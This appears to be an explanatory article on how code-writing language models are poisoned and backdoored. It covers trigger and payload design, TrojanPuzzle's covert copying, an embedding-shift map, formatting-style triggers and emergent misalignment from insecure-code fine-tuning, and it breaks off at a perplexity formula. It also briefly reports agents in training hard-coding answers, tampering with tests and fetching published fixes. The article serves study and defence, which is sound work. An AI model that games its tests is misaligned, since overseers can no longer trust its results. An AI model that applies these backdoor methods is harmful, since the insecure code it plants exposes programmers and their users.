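# Data Poisoning and Insecure Code in Language Models Used for Programming

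## How language models learn to write code, and what makes code insecure

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Program code is also text, so a language model can learn to write it. A *code model* is a language model that people use to write or complete code, whether its developers specialised it for programming or built it for general use. Programmers now leave a large part of their work to such models. Their code can be insecure because an attacker tampered with the text a model learned from, but a model may also write working code that an intruder can exploit without any such tampering, as human programmers have done for decades.

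Early code models completed lines of code. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), date the rapid improvement to around 2018–2019, when researchers began to combine large datasets of code with the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. In mid-2021 the company OpenAI released Codex, a model for writing code, and GitHub, the best-known site for storing and sharing code, previewed Copilot, a tool built on Codex that suggested what came next as the programmer typed. Later, programmers could ask a chat model a question in plain language and get a block of code in reply. A *coding agent* is a code model that reads files, runs commands and edits a whole project over many steps. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes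 models that search a project, change it, run its tests and repair their own failures. The Qwen Team (2026) reports in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* that the average number of turns one such agent took per task rose from 50 to 130 during training. An agent can make dozens of edits before anyone reads one, whereas a programmer using line completion saw each suggestion before accepting it.

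### A program that works and is insecure

Suppose a website needs a function that takes a user name and fetches that person's record from a database. The database accepts commands in SQL, a language for queries. Here are two ways to write the crucial line in Python:

```python
# joined: the name becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# parameterised: the name travels separately from the command
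db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The joined version inserts the name into the text of the command, between two quotation marks. The parameterised version sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately.

A programmer checks the function with *functional tests*, which show whether a program does what the task asked for but not how someone might misuse it. Looking up alice should return Alice's record, and looking up a name that nobody has should return nothing. Both versions pass these tests. Suppose a visitor then types `x' OR '1'='1` as the user name. In the joined version, the quotation mark after the x closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command to find every user whose name is x or for whom 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every record in the table. The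 parameterised version searches for a user whose name is the entire input and finds none.

(A tester who happened to try O'Brien would have seen the joined version fail, because the apostrophe breaks the command. It would have looked like a bug with Irish surnames.)

Security specialists distinguish a *weakness*, which is a type of mistake, from a *vulnerability*, which is a particular exploitable flaw in a particular product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives each weakness a number. The mistake in the joined lookup is SQL injection, or *CWE-89*. A separate public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual vulnerabilities. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which is based on the weaknesses behind 39,080 CVE records. If the joined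 lookup only ever receives names from a fixed list inside the program, no outsider can exploit it, so it counts as a weakness but not as a vulnerability.

*Static analysis* looks for weaknesses by examining the code's text without running it. A static analysis tool can follow the variable `name` from the web form into the command and flag the joined version. It may also flag code where the name comes from the harmless fixed list, and it will miss mistakes it has no rule for. A security test runs the program with hostile input, which gives firmer evidence, but only about the inputs someone thought to try. Researchers who run both functional and security tests can report a *secure-and-working rate*, the share of all tasks in which the model's code passes both. The joined lookup doesn't count toward this rate because it passes the functional tests but fails the security test.

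Most benchmarks have not tested whether code is secure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 149 papers on AI for code and found that code-generation benchmarks mostly score a program by whether it passes hidden test cases. Ji and colleagues worried that this gives developers an incentive to prioritize function over security when they train a model.

### The stages of training, and who can write to each

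Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model goes through an enormous corpus and learns to predict each token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) from the tokens before it. Few developers disclose what is in the corpus. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the corpus for a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of the six trained on 22 trillion tokens. The largest source of code, a public dataset called RefineCode, holds about 1.8 trillion tokens, and the web portion includes Wikipedia, Hacker News, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and several crawls of the open web. The Qwen Team gathered GitHub code in 370 programming languages for its own model and arranged about 600 billion tokens of it as whole repositories (each the collection of files for one project), so that the model could learn how files depend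 on one another.

Training a model to predict code does not teach it to distinguish safe continuations from unsafe ones. Public code contains both the safe and unsafe versions of the user lookup. A model trained on many queries built by joining strings will give that unsafe continuation a high probability wherever the surrounding code resembles those examples. Ji and colleagues point out that public repositories contain code with known vulnerabilities and mostly do not enforce secure coding practices.

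Almost anyone can add material to these sources. Publishing a GitHub repository or posting an answer on a programming forum takes an account and a few minutes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a less obvious route for datasets that are just lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy domains on the list and change the content they serve.

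Developers filter training data, but mostly for quality. For later stages of training, the K2 Team collected pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. It kept those that had been merged into the project's main branch, had a description longer than ten characters, and changed between one and fifteen files. One of its datasets used about 21 million of these pull requests from 2020 to 2024. None of the selection rules tests whether a change is secure. A merge does require approval from someone in charge of the project, which makes it harder for a stranger to add malicious code to an established project, but attackers can merge anything into repositories they own.

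Other models now write much of the training corpus too. About 10 trillion of the tokens behind K2-Horizon are synthetic. Its team had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write 259 million programming tasks, each inspired by a snippet of public Python code, and then write solutions to them. The team did not run the generated code to check it. It argues that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of sound tokens, so a few errors amount to ordinary noise. This seems right for scattered errors, but it is less reassuring about a weakness that recurs in the same form across many solutions, because a model trained to predict text learns patterns that repeat.

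The next stage is *fine-tuning*, which continues training on a much smaller set of examples that the developers have chosen, typically requests paired with good answers for the model to imitate. The Qwen Team used in-house material, recordings of agent sessions that had worked when executed, and answers to programming questions that it filtered for both functional correctness and security. It also had an agent act as the user, run the proposed code and report whether it helped. Such a filter would discard a lookup that crashes, but it would keep the joined version unless the security check caught it.

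Outsiders have less access to fine-tuning, since most of the examples come from a developer's own staff or from other models. But Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may collect instructions and ratings from large numbers of people, and the K2 Team took in public datasets at this stage as well. Once a model's weights (the numbers that training has set) are public, anyone can also fine-tune it further and publish the result.

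In *reinforcement learning*, the last stage, the model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task rather than by imitating answers. A program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score usually comes from functional tests. A developer gives the model a real project as it stood before a merged fix and asks it to repair the fault. The repair must make specified failing tests pass without breaking others that already passed. *Li²SAO* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if all these tests pass and 0 otherwise.

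Developers use this method because it works. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a model solved 31.9 percent of 270 held-out tasks on the first attempt before this training, 35.2 percent after fine-tuning, and 39.6 percent after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The figure was 43.0 percent when the reward also scored the agent's own checking.

Under the plain rule, though, both versions of the user lookup earn a 1. The reward doesn't favour the parameterised query, so the model can keep whatever habit it learned in pretraining. The KwaiKAT Team calls passing the tests "necessary but not sufficient". It found successful attempts that relied on hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests, and it filters them out. The Qwen Team caught its agents fetching the published fix from GitHub instead of working it out, and had to block the commands they used. In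 these cases the model passes the tests without solving the problem, and a careful developer can look for that. A joined query is harder to spot from the score because the function does work.

Some developers train code models to do more than pass functional tests. The Qwen Team's reinforcement learning included tasks in which the model had to write secure code or repair a vulnerability, with checks on both function and security. How much such tasks change the code a model usually writes has to be measured.

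Outsiders have only indirect access to this stage. Many of the tasks come from public pull requests, so if a project accepts a contributor's change, that contributor may supply both the reference solution and the test that defines success. Developers rewrite the task descriptions and remove tasks with faulty tests, but they do this to make the tasks solvable, and a reference solution with a weakness can still pass.

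### One insecure line, three possible causes

A reviewer finds the joined lookup in a project and learns that a coding agent wrote it. The reviewer cannot tell from the line alone why the agent wrote it.

The model most likely joined strings here because people often do so in the public code it learned from, and its tests never penalised the practice. This explanation involves no attacker. Studies have found this kind of insecure code in a substantial share of what models write.

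Another explanation is that someone interfered with training. *Data poisoning* means placing harmful examples in someone else's training data. The attacker might publish repositories full of joined queries and wait for a developer to collect them. *Model poisoning* means training a model to misbehave and then giving it to others. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the attacker controls part of the training data or the model itself. A data poisoner has to get examples past the developer's filters and hope they still affect the model when mixed with trillions of other tokens. A model poisoner controls the whole training run but must persuade people to use the result.

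Poisoning could make joined queries more common in everything the model writes, but ordinary testing would then have a fair chance of revealing the change. A *backdoor* is harder to detect. It is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the *trigger*. The insecure code that the attacker wants the model to write is the *payload*. Suppose the trigger is a feature found only in one company's projects. When that company asks for a user lookup, the model writes the joined version. Everyone else gets the parameterised version, including anyone who tests the model without the trigger. The NIST taxonomy notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise the odd behaviour would make users suspicious. Experimenters have planted working backdoors in code models in the laboratory. They measure a backdoor by its *attack success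 rate*, the share of triggered requests that the poisoned model answers with the payload.

In the remaining explanation, the attacker needs no access to training. A coding agent reads documentation, web pages and other people's files as it works. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in such text so that the model follows them instead of its user's. An attacker could use it to request the joined query or something much worse. Vassilev and colleagues compare the underlying flaw to SQL injection, which it closely resembles. In the joined lookup, the database receives the programmer's command and the visitor's input as one string and cannot distinguish between them. Similarly, a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a stranger's file as one stream of tokens. A parameterised query fixes the problem for databases by sending data separately from the command, but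 a language model has no separate channel for data. Attackers have already used prompt injection against coding tools outside the laboratory.

Static analysis may flag the joined line whatever its cause, and a programmer can then replace it. But the replacement fixes only that line. A poisoned model keeps its backdoor, and a file with hidden instructions continues to mislead agents that open it, so it matters to know the cause. Evidence about one cause is little help in estimating how common the others are.

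CSET's report was an early attempt to map these risks. Ji and colleagues sorted them into three categories: models that produce insecure code, models that are open to attack and manipulation, and downstream effects on software security generally. They group data poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection together as attacks, although each requires quite different access. They also point out that a code model with broad permissions inside a company's systems gives intruders one more way in, which has become more important as agents have spread.

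The downstream category is the most speculative. It covers the possibility that companies will write more code than they can maintain, or will cut the staff who review and patch it. It also covers a feedback loop, in which model-written code enters public repositories and is scraped to train later models. CSET's 2024 report called this loop likely but its effect on future models unknown. By 2026 the K2 Team was using one model to generate hundreds of billions of tokens of code to train another, so model-written code no longer had to be published before later models could learn from it.

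## Experiments that plant vulnerabilities through training data

To study data poisoning, researchers poison some of the files in a training set, train a model on the set and count how often the model writes the payload. They compare this with how often a model trained on clean data writes the same code.

The success rates from these experiments are hard to compare. Some researchers count only a model's first suggestion, while others let the model answer ten times and count a success if any answer contains the payload, which gives much higher figures. Researchers also assume different levels of attacker access, from a few public files to the whole training run.

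### Teaching a completion model weak encryption

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) made two code completion models suggest insecure encryption settings. One was Pythia, a small neural network from a Microsoft editor extension, which predicted only the names of functions and settings that belong to a library. The other was GPT-2, a transformer with a little over 100 million parameters, which could complete any text. According to the 2020 preprint, the team trained both models on Python code from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories, each in less than a day on a single graphics card.

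The attacker in these experiments cannot control what a programmer types, so the trigger has to occur naturally. The team used the places in a program where the programmer must choose a security setting, and tried three payloads there. The first was ECB, a way of encrypting data block by block in which identical blocks still look identical after encryption, so patterns in the data remain visible. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for encrypted connections that lets someone in the middle of a connection steal login details. The third was a low number of rounds for turning a password into an encryption key. The usual advice is at least 1,000, because every round slows down anyone trying to guess the password.

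None of these suggestions would look strange, because programmers still use all three settings. In Python, the name of the SSLv3 option also differs by only one character from the name of the most common option, which does not allow SSLv3.

The team carried out data poisoning by adding poisoned files to the corpus before training, and model poisoning by fine-tuning a clean model on poisoned files. It also built a targeted version of each attack, in which the attacker first looks for features that distinguish one project's files, such as a comment that opens every file. The poisoned files then use the insecure setting when those features are present and the safe setting when they are absent, so the features become part of the trigger.

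The table shows the percentage of cases in which the payload was GPT-2's first suggestion after each attack by Schuster and colleagues. Before poisoning, the figure was never above 2.8 percent. For targeted attacks, the number in brackets is the rate in projects the attacker did not target.

| Payload | Model poisoning, untargeted | Data poisoning, untargeted | Model poisoning, targeted | Data poisoning, targeted |
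|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB encryption | 75.3 | 16.2 | 60.2 (0.2) | 54.9 (23.1) |
| SSLv3 | 31.3 | 0.8 | 62.8 (0.5) | 12.1 (1.1) |
| Too few password rounds | 0.1 | 75.7 | 62.8 (0.2) | 49.3 (41.1) |

Targeted model poisoning consistently raised the likelihood of the insecure suggestion to about 60 percent in the victim's files and left it near zero elsewhere. In one case study, on a real program for downloading music, GPT-2 gave ECB a probability of 3.8 percent before the attack and 100 percent after it. In other people's files, the poisoned models were usually less likely than the clean model to make the insecure suggestion, because their training had included examples of the safe choice. Such a model would have scored better than the clean one on a security test of ordinary code.

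Data poisoning was far less consistent than model poisoning. The attack on password rounds affected projects that the attacker had not chosen almost as often as the targeted ones. The untargeted SSLv3 attack failed on GPT-2, but on Pythia it made SSLv3 the first suggestion 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for the ECB attack on the same model. Model poisoning also failed in one case. The untargeted attack on password rounds raised the average probability of too few rounds from 8.0 to 34.3 percent, but too few rounds almost never became the first suggestion.

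The team measured ordinary ability by checking how often the correct completion was among the model's top five. GPT-2 scored about 92.6 percent when clean and between 91 and 92 percent after model poisoning, while data poisoning did not lower its score. Pythia lost more under model poisoning, falling from 88.5 percent to 84.9 percent in the worst case.

In the data-poisoning half of this work, the poison was present from the start of training on code. Most later experiments add it in a final round of fine-tuning, which takes less compute. However, the corpus was small enough for a single graphics card to process in a day, far smaller than the 22 trillion tokens used to train most of the K2-Horizon models.

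### Payloads missing from the poisoned files

The poisoned files in that experiment contained the insecure setting in plain view, so a developer could find and discard many of them by running static analysis on the training data. In *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn to write a payload that never appeared in full in its training data. They called their attack TrojanPuzzle.

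The attacker leaves one word out of the payload and teaches the model to fill the gap by copying a word from a particular earlier line of the file. Each poisoned file demonstrates this rule with a different, meaningless word. In a real programmer's file, that earlier line normally contains the missing word, so the model copies it and writes the complete payload. The attack therefore works only for payloads that share a word with a line programmers would write anyway. For one of the payloads, 98 percent of the relevant files in the team's dataset had a suitable line.

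Aghakhani and colleagues studied two sizes of CodeGen, Salesforce's family of open models: 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2 percent, were poisoned. Their attacker supplies the poisoned files and does not need to know the model's design.

They tried four weaknesses, each in a separate model. In *cross-site scripting*, a website puts a visitor's text into a page without neutralising it, so the text can run as a program in other visitors' browsers. In *path traversal*, a visitor supplies a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. *Unsafe deserialisation* means rebuilding objects from received data in a way that can run code hidden in the data. The fourth was SQL injection. Its payload used placeholders, as the parameterised lookup does, but with a small mistake that cancels their protection. A reviewer who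 had learned to look for joined strings could easily miss the mistake.

The team gave each model 40 unfinished files per weakness and took ten suggestions per file. With TrojanPuzzle, the smaller model wrote the payload at least once for 20.4 percent of the files, averaged over the weaknesses and over three passes through the training data. The figure was 41.9 percent when the poisoned files contained the payload openly, and 41.3 percent when they contained the full payload in parts that do not run as code. With fifty suggestions per file, TrojanPuzzle reached 38.5 percent. Before fine-tuning, the base model averaged under 4 percent with ten suggestions per file, nearly all of it from path traversal.

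Requiring only one success in ten suggestions favors the attacker, since a programmer may see only one. Even so, a success shows that the model had learned the rule. The larger model was slightly harder to poison, with a success rate of 18.5 percent for TrojanPuzzle.

All the attacks were least successful at planting cross-site scripting vulnerabilities. The team attributes this to the rarity of the payload, which occurred only seven times in 18,310 public repositories. The path traversal payload, which was among the easiest to plant, occurred 504 times. If the team is right, poisoning reinforces an insecure pattern that a model has already learned more easily than it introduces a new one.

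In the path traversal trial, longer training made TrojanPuzzle less effective. It succeeded on 52.5 percent of files after two passes through the training data and on 17.5 percent after ten. This surprised the researchers, who had expected repetition to strengthen the attack.

They measured ordinary ability with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with functional tests. After three passes, the small poisoned models solved 14.6 percent of the problems within fifty attempts, compared with 17.7 percent for a model fine-tuned on clean data. Poisoned versions of the larger model did better than the clean one, solving about 34 percent compared with 31.7 percent. Poisoning did not lower scores consistently enough to warn a developer.

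Poisoning can also work without a trigger. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) tested this on models that turn an English description into a few lines of Python. The attacker controls a small part of a fine-tuning dataset and replaces safe code with insecure code that does the same job, leaving the paired descriptions unchanged. The model can then produce insecure code for anyone whose request resembles one of those descriptions.

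The researchers covered 24 weaknesses in three groups: unchecked input (including SQL injection), insecure configuration, and poor protection of data. They poisoned one group at a time with 5 to 40 examples, or 0.7 to 5.8 percent of the training set. Two of their models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, had been pretrained on code, while a third, simpler network had not. Given 100 test descriptions, the models trained without poisoned examples wrote no insecure code.

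With 20 poisoned examples, just under 3 percent of the data, CodeBERT wrote insecure code for 12 to 33 percent of the relevant descriptions and CodeT5+ for 33 to 41 percent. The network without pretraining stayed between 6 and 9 percent. Every five additional poisoned examples raised the rate in the two pretrained models by about 5 percentage points on average, and the highest rate was about 81 percent. Pretraining made the models better at learning from the fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples.

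These rates are rough, because each group had only 33 or 34 test descriptions and a single answer moves the result by 3 percentage points. Cotroneo and colleagues also describe the attack as hard to detect, because the quality of the pretrained models' code did not change significantly. But they measured quality by how closely the text of an answer matched a reference answer, and a close match is weak evidence that the code works. Because the attack has no trigger, anyone who tested the model's security on similar requests would see the damage, as the researchers did when they read the answers.

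### A general form for these attacks

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) puts the triggered attacks into a common mathematical form. Its attack has two components, a trigger pattern and a map M. The trigger pattern is text that already occurs in the intended victims' files. The map takes one token and returns another.

Let *a* be a token in the trigger and *b* a token that the payload needs. The attacker chooses the mapping M so that M(a) = b. The poisoned files contain many other pairs of a token *t* and M(t), but never *a* together with *b*. If the model learns M from these other pairs, it can infer *b* when a victim's file contains *a*.

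The attack by Schuster and colleagues uses no map, and its poisoned files contain the payload in full. In TrojanPuzzle, M(t) = t, so the model copies the token unchanged. Copying requires the trigger and the payload to share a token, and the Karlsruhe team found a usable trigger of this kind for only three of the seven weaknesses it studied.

The team's own attack removes the restriction by using the way language models represent tokens. A model turns each token into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that works as a position in space. Write E(t) for the position of token *t*. The new map shifts every token by the same distance in the same direction:

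```
d    = E(b) − E(a)
M(t) = the token whose position is closest to E(t) + d
```

From *a*, the shift lands exactly on *b*, because E(a) + d = E(b). From another token, it usually lands between tokens, so the attacker uses a nearby one. The rule is harder to learn than copying, but in principle it works for any trigger and any payload, so an attacker could choose a trigger based only on whom it singles out.

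Rubel and colleagues tested this on CodeGen models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 3 gigabytes of Python code, 2 percent of it poisoned. The trigger was a licence notice found in 0.13 percent of the files. They generated ten completions for each of up to 120 unfinished files, with and without the notice. They then measured the share of all completions that contained the payload, which is stricter than counting a file as a success if any of its ten completions contained it.

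For path traversal, the three models wrote the payload in 64, 77 and 73 percent of completions when the notice was present, and in 6 or 7 percent when it was absent. For ECB encryption, the smaller two reached 57 and 69 percent, while the largest reached 13 percent, about the same as without the trigger. The rate for unsafe deserialisation was 41 percent in the smallest model and 12 percent in the largest. Cross-site scripting and weak password hashing stayed at or below about 1 percent in all three models. The researchers again attribute some of the failures to rare payload code. They also computed the map from the smallest model's embeddings in every case, which may have weakened the attack on the other two.

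How successful an attack appears can depend heavily on the measure used. For one payload, a function that skips the check on a website's certificate, the largest model produced at least one insecure completion in ten attempts for 57 percent of files containing the trigger, but only 22 percent of all its completions for those files were insecure. Without the trigger, the figures were 41 and 11 percent, so an attacker would gain fairly little from adding it.

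The team also repeated the copying attack. The model was supposed to copy the first two digits of the year in a copyright notice and use them as the number of hashing rounds, which would be far below the recommended minimum of 1,000. One failure occurred because the larger models tended to copy the whole year, which gave 2,023 rounds, more than the minimum.

Another result from the copying attack qualifies TrojanPuzzle's success with 0.2 percent poison. At that level, with a common licence text as the trigger, the smallest model wrote the path traversal payload at least once in ten attempts for 35 percent of triggered files and 36 percent of untriggered ones. The clean model's figures were 15 and 18 percent. The poison had made the model less secure with or without the trigger, so it had not created a backdoor. At 1 percent poison, the figures were 83 percent for triggered files and 17 percent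 for untriggered ones. The amount of poison an attacker needs evidently depends on the trigger.

The poisoning did not show up in tests of general programming ability. The largest clean model solved 11.6 percent of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and its poisoned versions solved between 11.9 and 12.6 percent.

Another variant would let the attacker choose the payload later by writing a coded reference to it in a comment in the victim's project. It needed 10 percent poisoned data and worked well only when the model had to choose among five tokens or fewer. The researchers see no practical use for it in models of this size. Rubel and colleagues cite CodeBreaker (2024) as related work, in which Yan and colleagues used a language model to rewrite malicious code to make it less noticeable.

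### Formatting style as the trigger

All these triggers are particular pieces of text, but *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used the layout of a programmer's code as the trigger. Python ignores many differences in line breaks and spacing, so teams agree on a style and let a program called a formatter apply it. Sixty-eight percent of the most popular Python projects on GitHub that accept contributions enforce a style on proposed changes. A programmer who uses a formatter puts the trigger into every file without knowing it.

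In this model poisoning attack, the attacker downloads an open model, fine-tunes it, and publishes it on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, claiming that it writes secure and well-formatted code. The victim installs it as a code completion tool. After that, the attacker does nothing more and has no access to the victim's requests.

Tran and colleagues state the attacker's aim as a formula. With slightly simplified symbols, the attacker looks for the model *m* that makes this sum as large as possible:

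```
Pr[ D(m(P)) = 1 | c is in S ]  +  Pr[ D(m(P)) = 0 | c is not in S ]
```

P is a request made up of an instruction and the programmer's unfinished code *c*. S is the set of all code in the trigger style. D is a detector that returns 1 if the model's code has the chosen weakness and 0 otherwise. The first term is the attack success rate, the probability that the model's code has the weakness when the style is present. The second term is the probability that the code is free of the weakness when the style is absent.

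A perfect backdoor would score 2. A model that ignored formatting would score exactly 1 however insecure it was, because it would lose on the second term whatever it gained on the first. The formula therefore rewards only the difference in how insecure the model is between the two situations.

The researchers trained a separate poisoned model for each of five weaknesses: improper input validation (CWE-20), path traversal (CWE-22), operating-system command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89). Command injection resembles SQL injection, except that the visitor's text ends up in a command to the operating system. The three main models were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With 32, 70 and 14 billion parameters, they are much larger than the models in the earlier experiments. The Qwen model led a public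 ranking of open code models in May 2025, but open models have improved considerably since then.

To create the backdoor, the researchers first scanned 6 million public scripts for the five weaknesses and fine-tuned a model on the insecure ones. This raised the model's rate of faulty input validation from 3.4 to 38.2 percent, but its rate of cross-site scripting rose only from 0.5 to 2.3 percent, and there were too few examples of command injection to train on. So they had the Qwen model write about 119,000 scripts, some secure and some not, and sorted them with CodeQL, a static analysis tool.

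They then trained the model in two rounds. The first used about 100,000 real scripts in five common styles to teach the model to tell the styles apart. The second used matched examples of insecure code in the trigger style and secure code not in that style. Most experiments used the style of a formatter called Yapf as the trigger, because it is the most distinctive of the five.

The table gives the percentage of answers with the chosen weakness when the style was present and, after the slash, when it was absent. "Generated" means test files written by a model. "Real" means files from public repositories, selected because they called for the kind of code where the weakness can occur.

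| Weakness | Qwen, generated | Qwen, real | Llama, generated | DeepSeek, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 94.9 / 3.2 | 90.9 / 5.8 | 95.4 / 4.0 | 82.5 / 9.1 |
| Path traversal | 87.6 / 12.8 | 64.8 / 5.4 | 89.8 / 13.1 | 75.8 / 9.5 |
| Command injection | 93.0 / 24.4 | 80.9 / 3.6 | 89.7 / 22.6 | 68.9 / 33.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1 / 17.7 | 95.2 / 9.5 | 93.1 / 14.3 | 67.8 / 13.6 |
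| SQL injection | 67.2 / 25.3 | 35.3 / 1.1 | 71.7 / 18.0 | 27.5 / 13.8 |

The headline figure of 95 percent is for input validation in the Qwen model. On the formula's scale, that model scores about 1.92 on generated files, and the SQL injection model about 1.42. Tran and colleagues suggest that Qwen's original training against insecure code made SQL injection harder to plant.

The attack was less effective on real files for every weakness except cross-site scripting. For all five weaknesses, it was less effective still on a random sample of real scripts, most of which offered little opportunity for the mistake. Rates with the trigger on that sample ranged from 1 percent for SQL injection to 83 percent for cross-site scripting.

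Some of the rates after the slash are high, but the original Qwen model had comparable ones. It wrote path traversal weaknesses in 29.3 percent of the generated files without the trigger style, while the poisoned version did so in 12.8 percent. As with the targeted attacks on GPT-2, a buyer who tested the poisoned model on unformatted code could conclude that it was safer than the original. But the buyer would have a good chance of noticing the backdoor if any of the test files were in the trigger style, which is quite possible because popular styles are more common than a good trigger should be.

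The other four styles also worked as triggers, but less selectively. When the trigger was the style of Black, another formatter, the model produced command injection in 84.6 percent of files with the trigger and 48.4 percent of files without it.

Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the insecure training examples and to evaluate the results. They did this to avoid differences between tools, and it makes the comparison with the original model fair. However, the success rates count code that CodeQL flags, some of which may be impossible to exploit in practice. A victim who ran CodeQL would also see the same warnings.

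The models lost more of their ordinary ability than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a loss of less than 5 percent on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of basic Python problems. In the detailed results, the Qwen model fell from 85.4 percent on HumanEval to between 73.8 and 82.9 percent, depending on the weakness, and from 90.5 percent on MBPP to between 80.7 and 84.4 percent. The input validation model, which had the 95 percent success rate, lost 5.4 points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP. A user would probably not notice this in daily work, but someone who compared the published model's scores with those of the original might.

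Neither instructions nor further fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Adding instructions to write secure code left the success rate for input validation at 94.9 percent. In a smaller fourth model with 7 billion parameters, further fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts left the success rate for input validation at about 98 percent and reduced the rate for SQL injection only from 72 to 60 percent.

The experiment does not show that an outsider could corrupt a laboratory's own training data in this way, because the attacker here writes every example, sets the proportions and decides the order of training. The order seems to have been essential. When the team combined the poisoned examples with the 100,000 real scripts in a single round, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote insecure code at almost exactly its original rates, with or without the trigger. Someone who plants files for a laboratory to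 collect cannot arrange for the laboratory to train on them separately and last. Still, this one failure in one small model is weak evidence that mixing alone would protect against poisoning, and other teams created backdoors with a much smaller share of poisoned data in the mixture.

What *Poison with Style* does establish is a risk for people who install models from strangers.

### Effects outside programming

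The poisoning experiments measured ordinary ability with programming tasks, so they would have missed a change in how a model answers other questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found such a change when they fine-tuned models on insecure code. The models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. An aligned model behaves as its developers intend, which includes declining to harm people. The misalignment was emergent because the training examples included no request for it.

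*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, describes how Betley and colleagues took models that had already gone through alignment training and fine-tuned them on conversations in which the assistant gave code with vulnerabilities and presented it as ordinary help. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that Tran and colleagues later poisoned.

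Two control conditions narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code kept their normal general behaviour, so fine-tuning on a narrow set of programming answers was not enough to cause the change. The effect also did not appear when the training conversations framed insecure code as educational, which means that insecure code alone was not enough either. In the harmful condition, by contrast, the assistant gave people dangerous code as though it were fine. The models seem to have learned something about how the assistant treats its users and carried it over to other subjects.

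The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead emphasizes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment. Such an explanation has to account for the controls, where equally narrow training did not worsen the models' conduct.

This side effect would hinder a poisoner, because a coding assistant that insults people or gives them dangerous advice would soon attract attention. The finding is more worrying for developers, who could include working but insecure examples in a fine-tuning set by accident. But the models in this experiment trained on a set made up of insecure answers, and a normal fine-tuning set would contain a much smaller proportion of them.

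Betley and colleagues controlled the whole fine-tuning set, so their experiment shows that insecure code can produce the effect, but not whether an outsider could produce it in someone else's model. The experiments with planted vulnerabilities leave the same question open. The largest model in the data-poisoning experiments had 6 billion parameters. Except in a few small models trained from scratch, researchers added the poison in a final round of fine-tuning, and in the main tests they did no further training. A large developer would filter the same files, dilute them with other data, and train the model further afterwards. The little evidence on longer training is mixed. TrojanPuzzle faded with repeated passes over the data, while the style backdoor largely survived training on 8,000 secure scripts. Experiments of this design cannot show whether anyone has tried such an attack on a model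 that programmers use.

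## How much poisoned data is needed, and how well it can be detected

The difficulty of poisoning a large developer's model depends partly on how much material the attacker has to get into the training data. Experimenters usually give the amount as a share of the training set, such as the 0.2 percent of files in the TrojanPuzzle experiments. Research on pretraining also assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. If attackers do need a fixed percentage, the size of the corpus protects a large model. K2-Horizon was trained on 22 trillion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is 22 billion tokens, more text than most attackers could publish, let alone get a developer to collect.

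Zhang and colleagues could not test that assumption because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more text.

### A count instead of a percentage

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied model size and corpus size together. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random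 in each corpus and ran each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The team measured success by *perplexity*, which expresses how unpredictable a text is:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) )
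```

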